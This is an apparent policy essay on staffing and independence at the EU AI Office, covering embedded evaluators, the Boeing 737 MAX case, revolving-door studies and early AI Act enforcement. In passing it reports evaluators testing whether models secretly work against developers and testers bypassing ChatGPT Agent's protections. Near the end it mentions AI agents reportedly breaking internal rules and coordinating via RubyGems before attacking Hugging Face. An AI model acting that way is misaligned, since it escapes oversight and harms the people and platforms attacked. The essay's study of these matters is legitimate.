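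Finally, developers pay for some outside tests, which costs the regulator nothing but lets the developer choose the tester. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. California's 2025 frontier AI law is weaker, since it makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require an audit.

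### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI each promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic has since largely done so, while OpenAI has agreed to something narrower.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it would pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

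The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and can publish their findings without approval. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data and model design. It can redact passages in those categories, but METR may tell the public if it thinks the redactions are excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

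METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and that evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models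 during training, mostly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This falls short of what Altman promised, as the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

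The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation can still criticise that company. In May 2026, months before it got its desks at Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how staff used the model gave little evidence about the overall risk. The AI Office could use such a review to decide which documents to demand.

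But embedded evaluators don't work for the AI Office or any other regulator. The company can end the arrangement, and nothing announced so far requires the evaluators to give a regulator the evidence behind a redacted passage. There are also very few of them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He sells security services, but the staffing numbers support him, since a full test of one model for four risks could take 48 people.

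### The case for private regulators

Some people would go further and let private organisations do most of the supervising. Under Ball's plan for licensed private certifiers, a developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing its models. The government could license several certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

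Ball's main argument is that a private body can adapt faster than a government regulator. He estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year, so an ability that is expensive today may cost a tenth as much in 12 months. Legal definitions also go out of date. Several thresholds based on training computation did not cover the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. A private body could change its tests in a week, hire someone from any country and match a competing salary offer, while the AI Office would need an amended regulation or a new budget for some of this. Recruitment so far supports his argument, as METR and Apollo have attracted the kind of people governments are struggling to hire.

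The usual objection is that a company that can choose its regulator will choose a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against regulators competing to be lenient, but the risk remains. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from it in consulting fees than in audit fees.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In 2013 the economists reported that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and that the plants they audited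 cut their pollution.

So private auditors can do honest work if someone other than the audited company chooses, pays and checks them. Checking them is the hardest condition to meet in AI, because evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure a model, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney again. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less reliable as tests move from single models to systems of several agents. "It's a mess," she said. If two private bodies disagreed about a model, the government might not be able to tell whether one was lenient or the other was wrong.

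Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They say private firms, under public oversight, could more efficiently audit companies' management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. This division seems sensible, but it leaves public bodies with the tests that generalists are least able to do.

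### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft is safe enough to carry passengers, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking. The FAA once appointed these employees itself, and they dealt directly with the agency. In 2009, Boeing joined a system under which the company selected and managed them. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50 staff.

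Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA let Boeing approve 28 of the 87 certification plans, which set out how the company would show that the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for approving 79 of 91 plans.

The aircraft's engines were larger than those of older 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

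Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

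Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and correct it within seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees with this authority, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

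On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In December the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

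An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

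These findings don't show that a regulator should never delegate. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the delegation system in January 2020, and the FAA's acting head had told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The FAA had engineers who could have understood MCAS, but it delegated the review before the design was final, and the engineers who should have reconsidered that choice never heard that the design had changed. Even after the first crash, the FAA did not act firmly enough, despite a clear warning in its own analysis.

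Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and to give them advisers inside the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and their managers face penalties for pressuring those employees. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical design features. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against these employees, partly because the company still influenced their pay.

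The AI Office formally makes its own decisions, but it relies on tests that developers' employees design and run. A developer can also change a model after testing it, for instance by giving it new tools or more computing time. An official who reads the original report would have to hear about the change and know that it could make the results worthless.

### How much a buyer of expertise has to know

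The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the companies that run nuclear sites to be "intelligent customers". A company may hire contractors for difficult work, but it must employ people who can recognise when it needs help, specify the job, supervise it and judge the result. The company also remains responsible for safety. In 1998 government inspectors found that the operator of Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, had relied so much on contractors that it weakened its own technical and management base.

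The requirement applies to operators rather than regulators, but the reasoning fits both. Suppose the AI Office pays a contractor to find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The office's own staff would have to do four things:

- **Specify the test.** They decide which version of the model to test, with or without safeguards, and how much computing time, which tools and how many attempts it gets. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An official who copied an old contract might buy a test of conversation when the risk comes from an agent that acts by itself.
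- **Supervise the work.** They read records of the model's attempts while there is still time to change the method.
- **Judge the result.** They repeat some of the tests, look for cheating and ask what else could explain a failure.
- **Act on it.** They explain the finding to the Commission's managers and lawyers, and answer the developer's objections.

A case from 2025 shows why supervision matters. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), staff at the American testing centre, then called CAISI, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. After more analysis, they combined the weaknesses with another kind of attack and got past the product's protections about half the time. If they had been contractors whose time ran out a week earlier, they might have reported the weaknesses as harmless, and a generalist supervising them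 would have had no reason to pay for another week.

The size of the smallest adequate team depends on how much the office checks. Suppose contractors do ten full assessments a year, which would take them 2,880 person-weeks. If the office's specialists repeat a tenth of that work, they need 288 person-weeks. If two of them also spend a week specifying the tests and a week judging the results for each of four risks, ten models add 160 more. With 44 working weeks a year, that makes

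(288 + 160) / 44 ≈ 10

or about ten full-time specialists, plus lawyers and people to manage the contracts. Two specialists for each risk and two engineers to run the office's own tests also come to ten. With only one specialist per risk, a single resignation would leave the office unable to judge a contractor's work on that risk.

The office needs at least ten specialists, even if all of them have tested frontier models before. They would also have to keep testing models themselves, because people who only read contractors' reports gradually lose the ability to criticise them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's safety unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The unit may already have ten such specialists, but there is no public breakdown of its staff's careers. If it has fewer, the office will have to recruit them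 from AI companies, AISI or the few nonprofits that now also work with the developers.

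## Hiring from AI companies: what it brings and what it risks

Many of the people who have elicited dangerous abilities from a frontier model learned to do it at an AI company. A regulator that hires them gets their experience immediately, but some of them may own shares in the companies they supervise, have friends there or hope to go back. The movement of staff between a regulator and its industry is called the "revolving door". Critics fear that it leads to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns where officials go after they leave rather than where they came from.

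### What former developers know

A model report describes finished work, and someone who has helped write one knows how that work is usually done. Developers test several versions of a model while they train it, so the version they release may not be the one they tested longest. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days and often ran them on earlier versions. OpenAI replied that those versions were essentially the same as the ones it released. A former tester would want to know when each test was run, and on which version, before looking at the scores.

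Former employees also know what records a developer is likely to keep. These may include logs of individual test runs, a list of tests the team planned and then dropped, messages in which testers argued about a result, and the memo managers read before approving the release. Confidentiality agreements bar recruits from bringing such documents with them or revealing trade secrets, but recruits can usually use their general knowledge of the work to help the regulator ask for specific types of record. A developer would find it harder to answer such a request with a summary.

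They know, too, which claims are easy to make. A company can truthfully write that experts attacked its safeguards "extensively" without saying for how many hours, or that a model gives no "significant" help with weapons without saying what would count as significant. It can report an average that hides a danger. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of attempts, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has a chance of at least one success of

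1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Working at an AI company doesn't guarantee knowledge of how models are tested. Someone who sold subscriptions or wrote policy papers there may never have seen a test run, and a tester knows only how that company did things at the time. People from AISI or METR often have much the same experience without owning shares in an AI company.

### Shares, jobs, friends and habits of thought

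AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a recruit keeps shares worth 1 million euros and works on a decision that would cut the company's value by 10%, the recruit stands to lose 100,000 euros, about as much as the highest annual salary in the AI Office's 2025 adverts. A recruit with shares in a competitor would have the opposite incentive. The company may also be able to put pressure on the recruit. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

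The hope of a later job can affect officials who have never worked in the industry. Over five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they planned to represent companies before the agency, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* The influence of friendships is harder to measure, because an official who used to share an office with a developer's head of testing may clear up a doubt by phone instead of sending a formal request, leaving no record of the answer.

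Bias can also come from a shared view of the problem. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014), a law professor, uses the term "cultural capture" for the influence an industry can have on its regulators without offering them anything. Regulators tend to trust people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz results but in fact almost at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

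Kwak also describes how staff of a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator.

The theory of cultural capture is plausible but hard to test, because an official who agrees with a bank may have been persuaded by a good argument. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. He later told ProMarket that he thought cultural capture had become less common.

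Officials who have never worked for a developer are at risk too. Kwak notes that status matters most where people find it hard to learn for themselves. A generalist who can't check a claim about a model may therefore defer to a famous researcher more readily than the researcher's former colleague would. The former colleague may be more inclined to assume that the researcher means well.

### Three studies of the revolving door

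deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers couldn't judge the lawyers by their victories, because 93% of cases ended in settlements. They looked instead at the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

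SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had handled cases with 28% higher damages than those who joined a median firm. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Ability may explain both the better results and the better job offers, but the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for education, experience and the chance of leaving.

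The study has two important limits. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff. The data also begin when the SEC files a case, so they would not show a lawyer favouring a future employer by never bringing one. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found former SEC employees contacting current ones long before cases reached court.

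Patent examiners behaved differently. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied just over a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office from 2001 to 2015. Law firms file most applications on inventors' behalf, and these firms also hire examiners. The office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist group, so examiners can't choose easy applications from firms they like.

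Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. If another firm could expect 67 grants from 100 applications, the future employer would get about 76 to 79. A simplified version of the researchers' model is

y = θx + m

where y is how generously the examiner treats a firm, x is how much the examiner wants to work there, m is what the examiner thinks the application deserves, and θ is the effect of wanting the job. If θ is positive, job prospects make the examiner lenient. If it is negative, they make the examiner tougher.

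A patent examiner who admires a firm's work might grant its applications on merit and also want to join it, so a high grant rate for a future employer doesn't by itself show leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how each examiner treated different firms, including firms that could have hired the examiner but didn't. Among these, firms in the same postcode as the eventual employer received 6.2–11% more grants. The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring, and it extended to firms near the examiner's old university. Patents granted to a future employer later received 21–27% fewer citations, which suggests that they were worse. This is strong evidence of leniency, although it doesn't show that anyone made an explicit deal.

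*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the careers of 34,064 current and former US banking regulators, collected from a professional networking website. It compares their job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues think regulators may become more valuable to banks by learning complicated rules, which would give them a reason to favour complexity rather than leniency.

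This evidence is weaker than the patent study's because it covers only totals, which can't show how a particular examiner treated a particular bank. A few lenient people could also go unnoticed among thousands of job moves. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent".

### Why the results differ

Law firms often hire both SEC lawyers and patent examiners, but for different reasons. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who can win difficult cases, and an SEC lawyer shows that ability by being tough on the current defendant. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its application. The examiner's name is on the letter, and a busy supervisor usually approves the decision without much checking. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise argues that the effects vary between agencies.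 In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas judged the research inconclusive even for the SEC alone.

An AI evaluator's work partly resembles both jobs. An evaluator who finds a weakness that a developer's own team missed gets good publicity, and the developer may well want to hire them. But much of an evaluator's leniency would be invisible, such as stopping a test after the first failure or accepting a doubtful explanation for a strange result. There are also so few frontier developers that nearly all of them are prospective employers. Without a second specialist to check the work, the AI Office should therefore worry more about the patent result than about the SEC one.

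Both studies are about people leaving their agencies. deHaan and colleagues also examined a smaller set of 195 pairings of cases with lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, and found no systematic difference in those lawyers' results. Most patent examiners join straight from university. Refusing to hire anyone from industry would therefore do nothing about the bias that has the best evidence.

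### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The most public argument about hiring an AI researcher into government was over Paul Christiano, and it had little to do with shares or jobs. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign if he joined the new US AI Safety Institute.

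They reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics say these movements neglect present harms from AI, such as bias, in favour of possible catastrophes. One source also claimed that the government had rushed the appointment through. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, though he understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive.

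NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano as head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, but the revolt is much less certain than the appointment. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge" and did not say how many people had threatened to leave. Ars Technica found no public statement from any NIST employee who was considering leaving, and the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so it is unclear whether anyone resigned. The reports do not prove that NIST's scientists rejected an outsider.

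The worry about a shared worldview was still reasonable, and it also applies to people from outside companies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Ben Buchanan worked for the government on loan from a Georgetown University research centre. Between 2019 and 2021, the centre had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so the link was indirect. But rules about owning shares would not cover it, and a rule broad enough to cover it would exclude many of the people who study AI safety.

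A clearer conflict arose in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, while still a senior technical adviser at the American testing centre. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. It also says he will recuse himself at the centre from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. When he joined the centre in 2024, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. His recusal protects the centre's independence, but the centre loses his help with testing models, the work he knows best.

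Others have moved from public bodies to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. That year Rishi Sunak, whose government launched AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither move shows that Kelly or Sunak favoured a company while in office, but current staff can see from both that such jobs exist.

Moves from AI companies into government can fail too, as Collin Burns's brief time at the testing centre showed. According to most reports, the White House removed him because he had worked at Anthropic, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that the plan changed while he was still joining. Either way, the centre lost a director who had worked at two frontier developers.

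### What safeguards cost in recruits

The EU Staff Regulations, whose rules on conflicts of interest and outside work also cover contract agents, leave much to the Commission's judgement. Candidates must declare any conflict of interest on a form before the Commission hires them. Staff need permission for outside work and may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. They also may not keep a financial interest in a company under the Commission's authority if the kind or size of that interest could impair their independence. The regulations do not set an amount, so a recruit from Google would not automatically have to sell every Alphabet share.

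For two years after leaving, former staff must tell the Commission about any new job. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. It has 30 working days to reply, and if it doesn't reply in time, the job is considered approved. For the first 12 months, former senior officials normally also may not lobby their old colleagues on matters they were responsible for.

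| Safeguard | Bias it addresses | Whom it would probably put off |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | Profit from a lenient decision | People with large holdings that they expect to rise |
| Standing aside from cases about a former employer | Old loyalties and friendships | Few people, but the regulator loses their work on those cases |
| A long ban on joining developers afterwards | Hope of a later job | Many younger specialists, especially on short contracts |
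| A paid waiting period | Hope of a later job, at least in part | Fewer people, because they still have an income |
| A second specialist who repeats some of the tests | Leniency of any kind | Almost nobody, though it takes staff time |

Requiring recruits to sell their shares seems worthwhile despite the drawbacks. An AI specialist who has already accepted a large pay cut may hesitate to give up future gains as well, and shares in an unlisted company can be difficult to sell. The American government eases the burden by letting officials who must sell postpone the tax on their gains if they reinvest in approved assets, such as government bonds or diversified funds. European governments could offer something similar, although taxes on such gains are mostly a national matter. A regulator could also let recruits sell over several months and keep them off the company's cases until they have sold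 all their shares.

Standing aside works only if someone else can take over. If a team had two specialists for each risk and both biology specialists came from the same developer, nobody on the team could judge that developer's biological tests. The AI Office could avoid this by hiring from different companies, or by pairing each person who worked at a developer with someone from AISI or a university.

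Of the safeguards, waiting periods hurt recruitment the most. The AI Office's first contracts last one year, and few people would accept one if they then had to stay out of their field for two years. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restrictions on later jobs can discourage talented people from joining, even though their own study found leniency. Banking regulators already have trouble keeping staff. Of the staff who started in 1988, 88% stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the most educated tended to leave soonest.

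Paying departing staff to wait would be affordable. If the 40 recruits planned for 2027 all stayed for six years, about seven would leave each year, and paying each of them 100,000 euros for a year would cost 700,000 euros annually. If they stayed for two years on average, 20 would leave each year, at a cost of 2 million euros. But a ban on contact with the regulator doesn't stop former staff from advising an employer privately. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* made this point about Robert Khuzami, who set up the SEC's specialist units after Madoff and then joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. He could not appear before the SEC for a year but could help his colleagues prepare.

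### What officials and legislative staff bring

Career officials usually have no shares in AI companies and no former colleagues there. Some have spent years questioning firms that did not want to answer, and they know how to put events in order, notice a missing document and ask again when a reply avoids the question. Someone with those skills would probably have pursued the "no activity" reply in the Madoff case. But investigators learn them by working on cases, and a policy official or parliamentary aide may never have worked on one.

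Legislative staff know more about what a law is for. When lawmakers negotiated the AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave general-purpose models to codes of conduct. An aide who followed those talks knows what each side gave up, which wording reflects the compromise, and which arguments companies are likely to bring back. This knowledge helps in choosing cases and drafting guidance, but it helps less in court, because judges interpret the text and its stated aims and won't rely on an aide's memory of the negotiations.

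The same experience can bias an aide. People who fought for a provision may read it too broadly or find it hard to admit it doesn't work. They may distrust a company because it lobbied against them, or be reluctant to embarrass a former employer in Parliament. Kwak observes that people who choose to work at the US Environmental Protection Agency probably hold strong views on protecting the environment, which helps them resist industry. But some critics say environmental groups have captured the agency instead. Someone who joins the AI Office to defend a law they helped write could have a similar strength and weakness.

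Conflict-of-interest rules handle political commitments badly, since these are much harder to declare on a form than shareholdings. The SEC's top leadership has a built-in balance between parties, but *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* points out that no such rule covers its thousands of other staff. Political tests for technical posts would be worse than the problem. A more practical rule would bar former aides from leading a case that depends on a provision they negotiated, but still let colleagues ask them what the provision was meant to do.

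A background in government does not guarantee independence later. Kwak cites a count of 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. An official who knows the AI Act well may be as attractive to a developer as an engineer who knows how to test a model, so the rules on jobs after leaving the regulator should apply to both. In a case about OpenAI, the AI Office could ask a former Google tester to repeat some of the tests and a career investigator to decide which records to demand. Each would have to explain in writing any decision to stop a test or drop a question.

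## Judging the staff by their work: the first months of EU enforcement

If the AI Office's staff explain in writing why they stopped a test or dropped a question, those explanations will stay inside the Commission. Outsiders have to judge the staff by what becomes public, and five signs are useful:

| Sign of competence | What failure looks like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests ask for the records that matter | A developer can answer with policies and summaries | Staff already had the records, or lawyers narrowed the request |
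| Staff can repeat or challenge a developer's test | The office never disagrees with a developer | The tests were sound, or the office lacked access or computers |
| Staff act quickly on an incident | Weeks pass before anyone asks for the logs | The developer reported late, the office had no power yet, or it acted in confidence |
| Decisions survive in court | A court finds the technical evidence weak | The law is new and judges read it differently |
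| Specialists stay | Experienced testers leave within a year or two | Low pay, short contracts or family reasons |

A good record can also mislead, because an office that brought only easy cases would win them all. The courts are also slow to review decisions. The Commission fined Intel in 2009, and the General Court annulled the fine 13 years later.

When a court annuls a decision, the reason matters more for judging the staff than the annulment itself. Better economists might have saved the fine on Intel, but engineers could not have prevented the ruling on Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees, because the Commission's error was using the wrong kind of legal act.

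### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right for the first letters, because a Commission spokesman said on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

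The later date, Saturday 29 August, probably comes from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote that weekend. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes the post. The Commission does not appear to have published the letters or a dated notice of them, so the 24 August date depends on Mätzler's account, but it fits the other evidence.

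Sources also disagree about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Only a request by formal decision compels a reply. Mondaq explains that the AI Act now has the same two types of request for AI systems that the office supervises directly, such as those built into very large platforms. However, Mondaq describes the August requests to model developers as binding.

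The law supports Mondaq. The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official text on requests to model developers, does not distinguish between simple and formal requests. The developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 provides for fines if it doesn't. A request under Article 91 is therefore binding whatever its title. The title was still unfortunate, because a company that failed to reply could claim it had thought the request was optional. If the title was a mistake, it was a legal one that having more AI researchers on staff would not have prevented.

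Accounts of the contents agree fairly well. One set of questions dealt with safety and security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a report by the news site Euractiv, and Mondaq give its main subjects:

- how the company protects its models and the buildings and computers that hold them, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
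- what access it gives outside evaluators, and what it did about their safety recommendations
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The question about evaluators' recommendations is a good one because the office can check the answer with someone other than the developer. If METR made ten recommendations to a company and the company listed six, the office could find the missing four by asking METR. The SEC's examiners needed to make the same kind of check on Madoff.

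These are only subjects, though, and how much a developer has to reveal depends on the wording of the questions. A company can answer "What access do you give evaluators?" with a page of policy, but it would find it harder to evade a request for every recommendation since January, with the date and the action taken. None of the published accounts mentions token budgets, cheating or tests without safeguards, although the letters may have included questions about all three.

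The other set of letters concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The letters asked them for the summary and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an official from the office had already complained in March that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including through this summary.

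A generalist can do most of this work. Anyone can check whether a summary is on a company's website, and a copyright lawyer can judge much of what it contains. If two officials spent two weeks on each of 30 replies, the work would take 120 person-weeks, or about three and a half weeks for the whole compliance unit, which had 34 people in July. Using the safety unit's few model testers for this would be a mistake.

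The sources differ on how the two sets of questions fit together. Mätzler describes requests to developers in general, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, while Mondaq and Nemko Digital describe separate sets. The spokesman's "more than 30" companies may therefore include some that received only the copyright questions.

Some leading developers did not receive the safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This saves work, but informal answers are worth less because the Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect information in reply to a request, while the AI Act has no equivalent fine for what its staff tell officials in a meeting. Christoph had suggested in May that the office question everyone who had signed the code of practice, to establish a baseline and find gaps early. The office moved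 about as quickly as he hoped, but it seems to have questioned fewer of the most important companies than he suggested.

Mätzler's assessment is the closest thing to an outside review of the requests. He writes that they were "not as simple as the title may suggest" and that the office "has done its homework". His firm earns money by helping companies with such requests, so he has some interest in making them sound demanding. But a lawyer who represents companies would also notice a careless questionnaire. By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to the news site Arab48.

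### The response to the break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in happened in July, a few weeks before the AI Office received its powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an association of small technology companies that called Europe's response "silence". A Commission official told Soares the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. On 1 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission took the incidents very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but he gave no details.

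Two weeks later the Commission sounded less patient. A spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. Officials in Brussels mentioned OpenAI models that had used websites or communication channels against internal rules. They also mentioned RubyGems, a software platform that the agents had reportedly used to communicate before they attacked Hugging Face. Someone at the Commission had evidently followed the technical details, at least once they were public.

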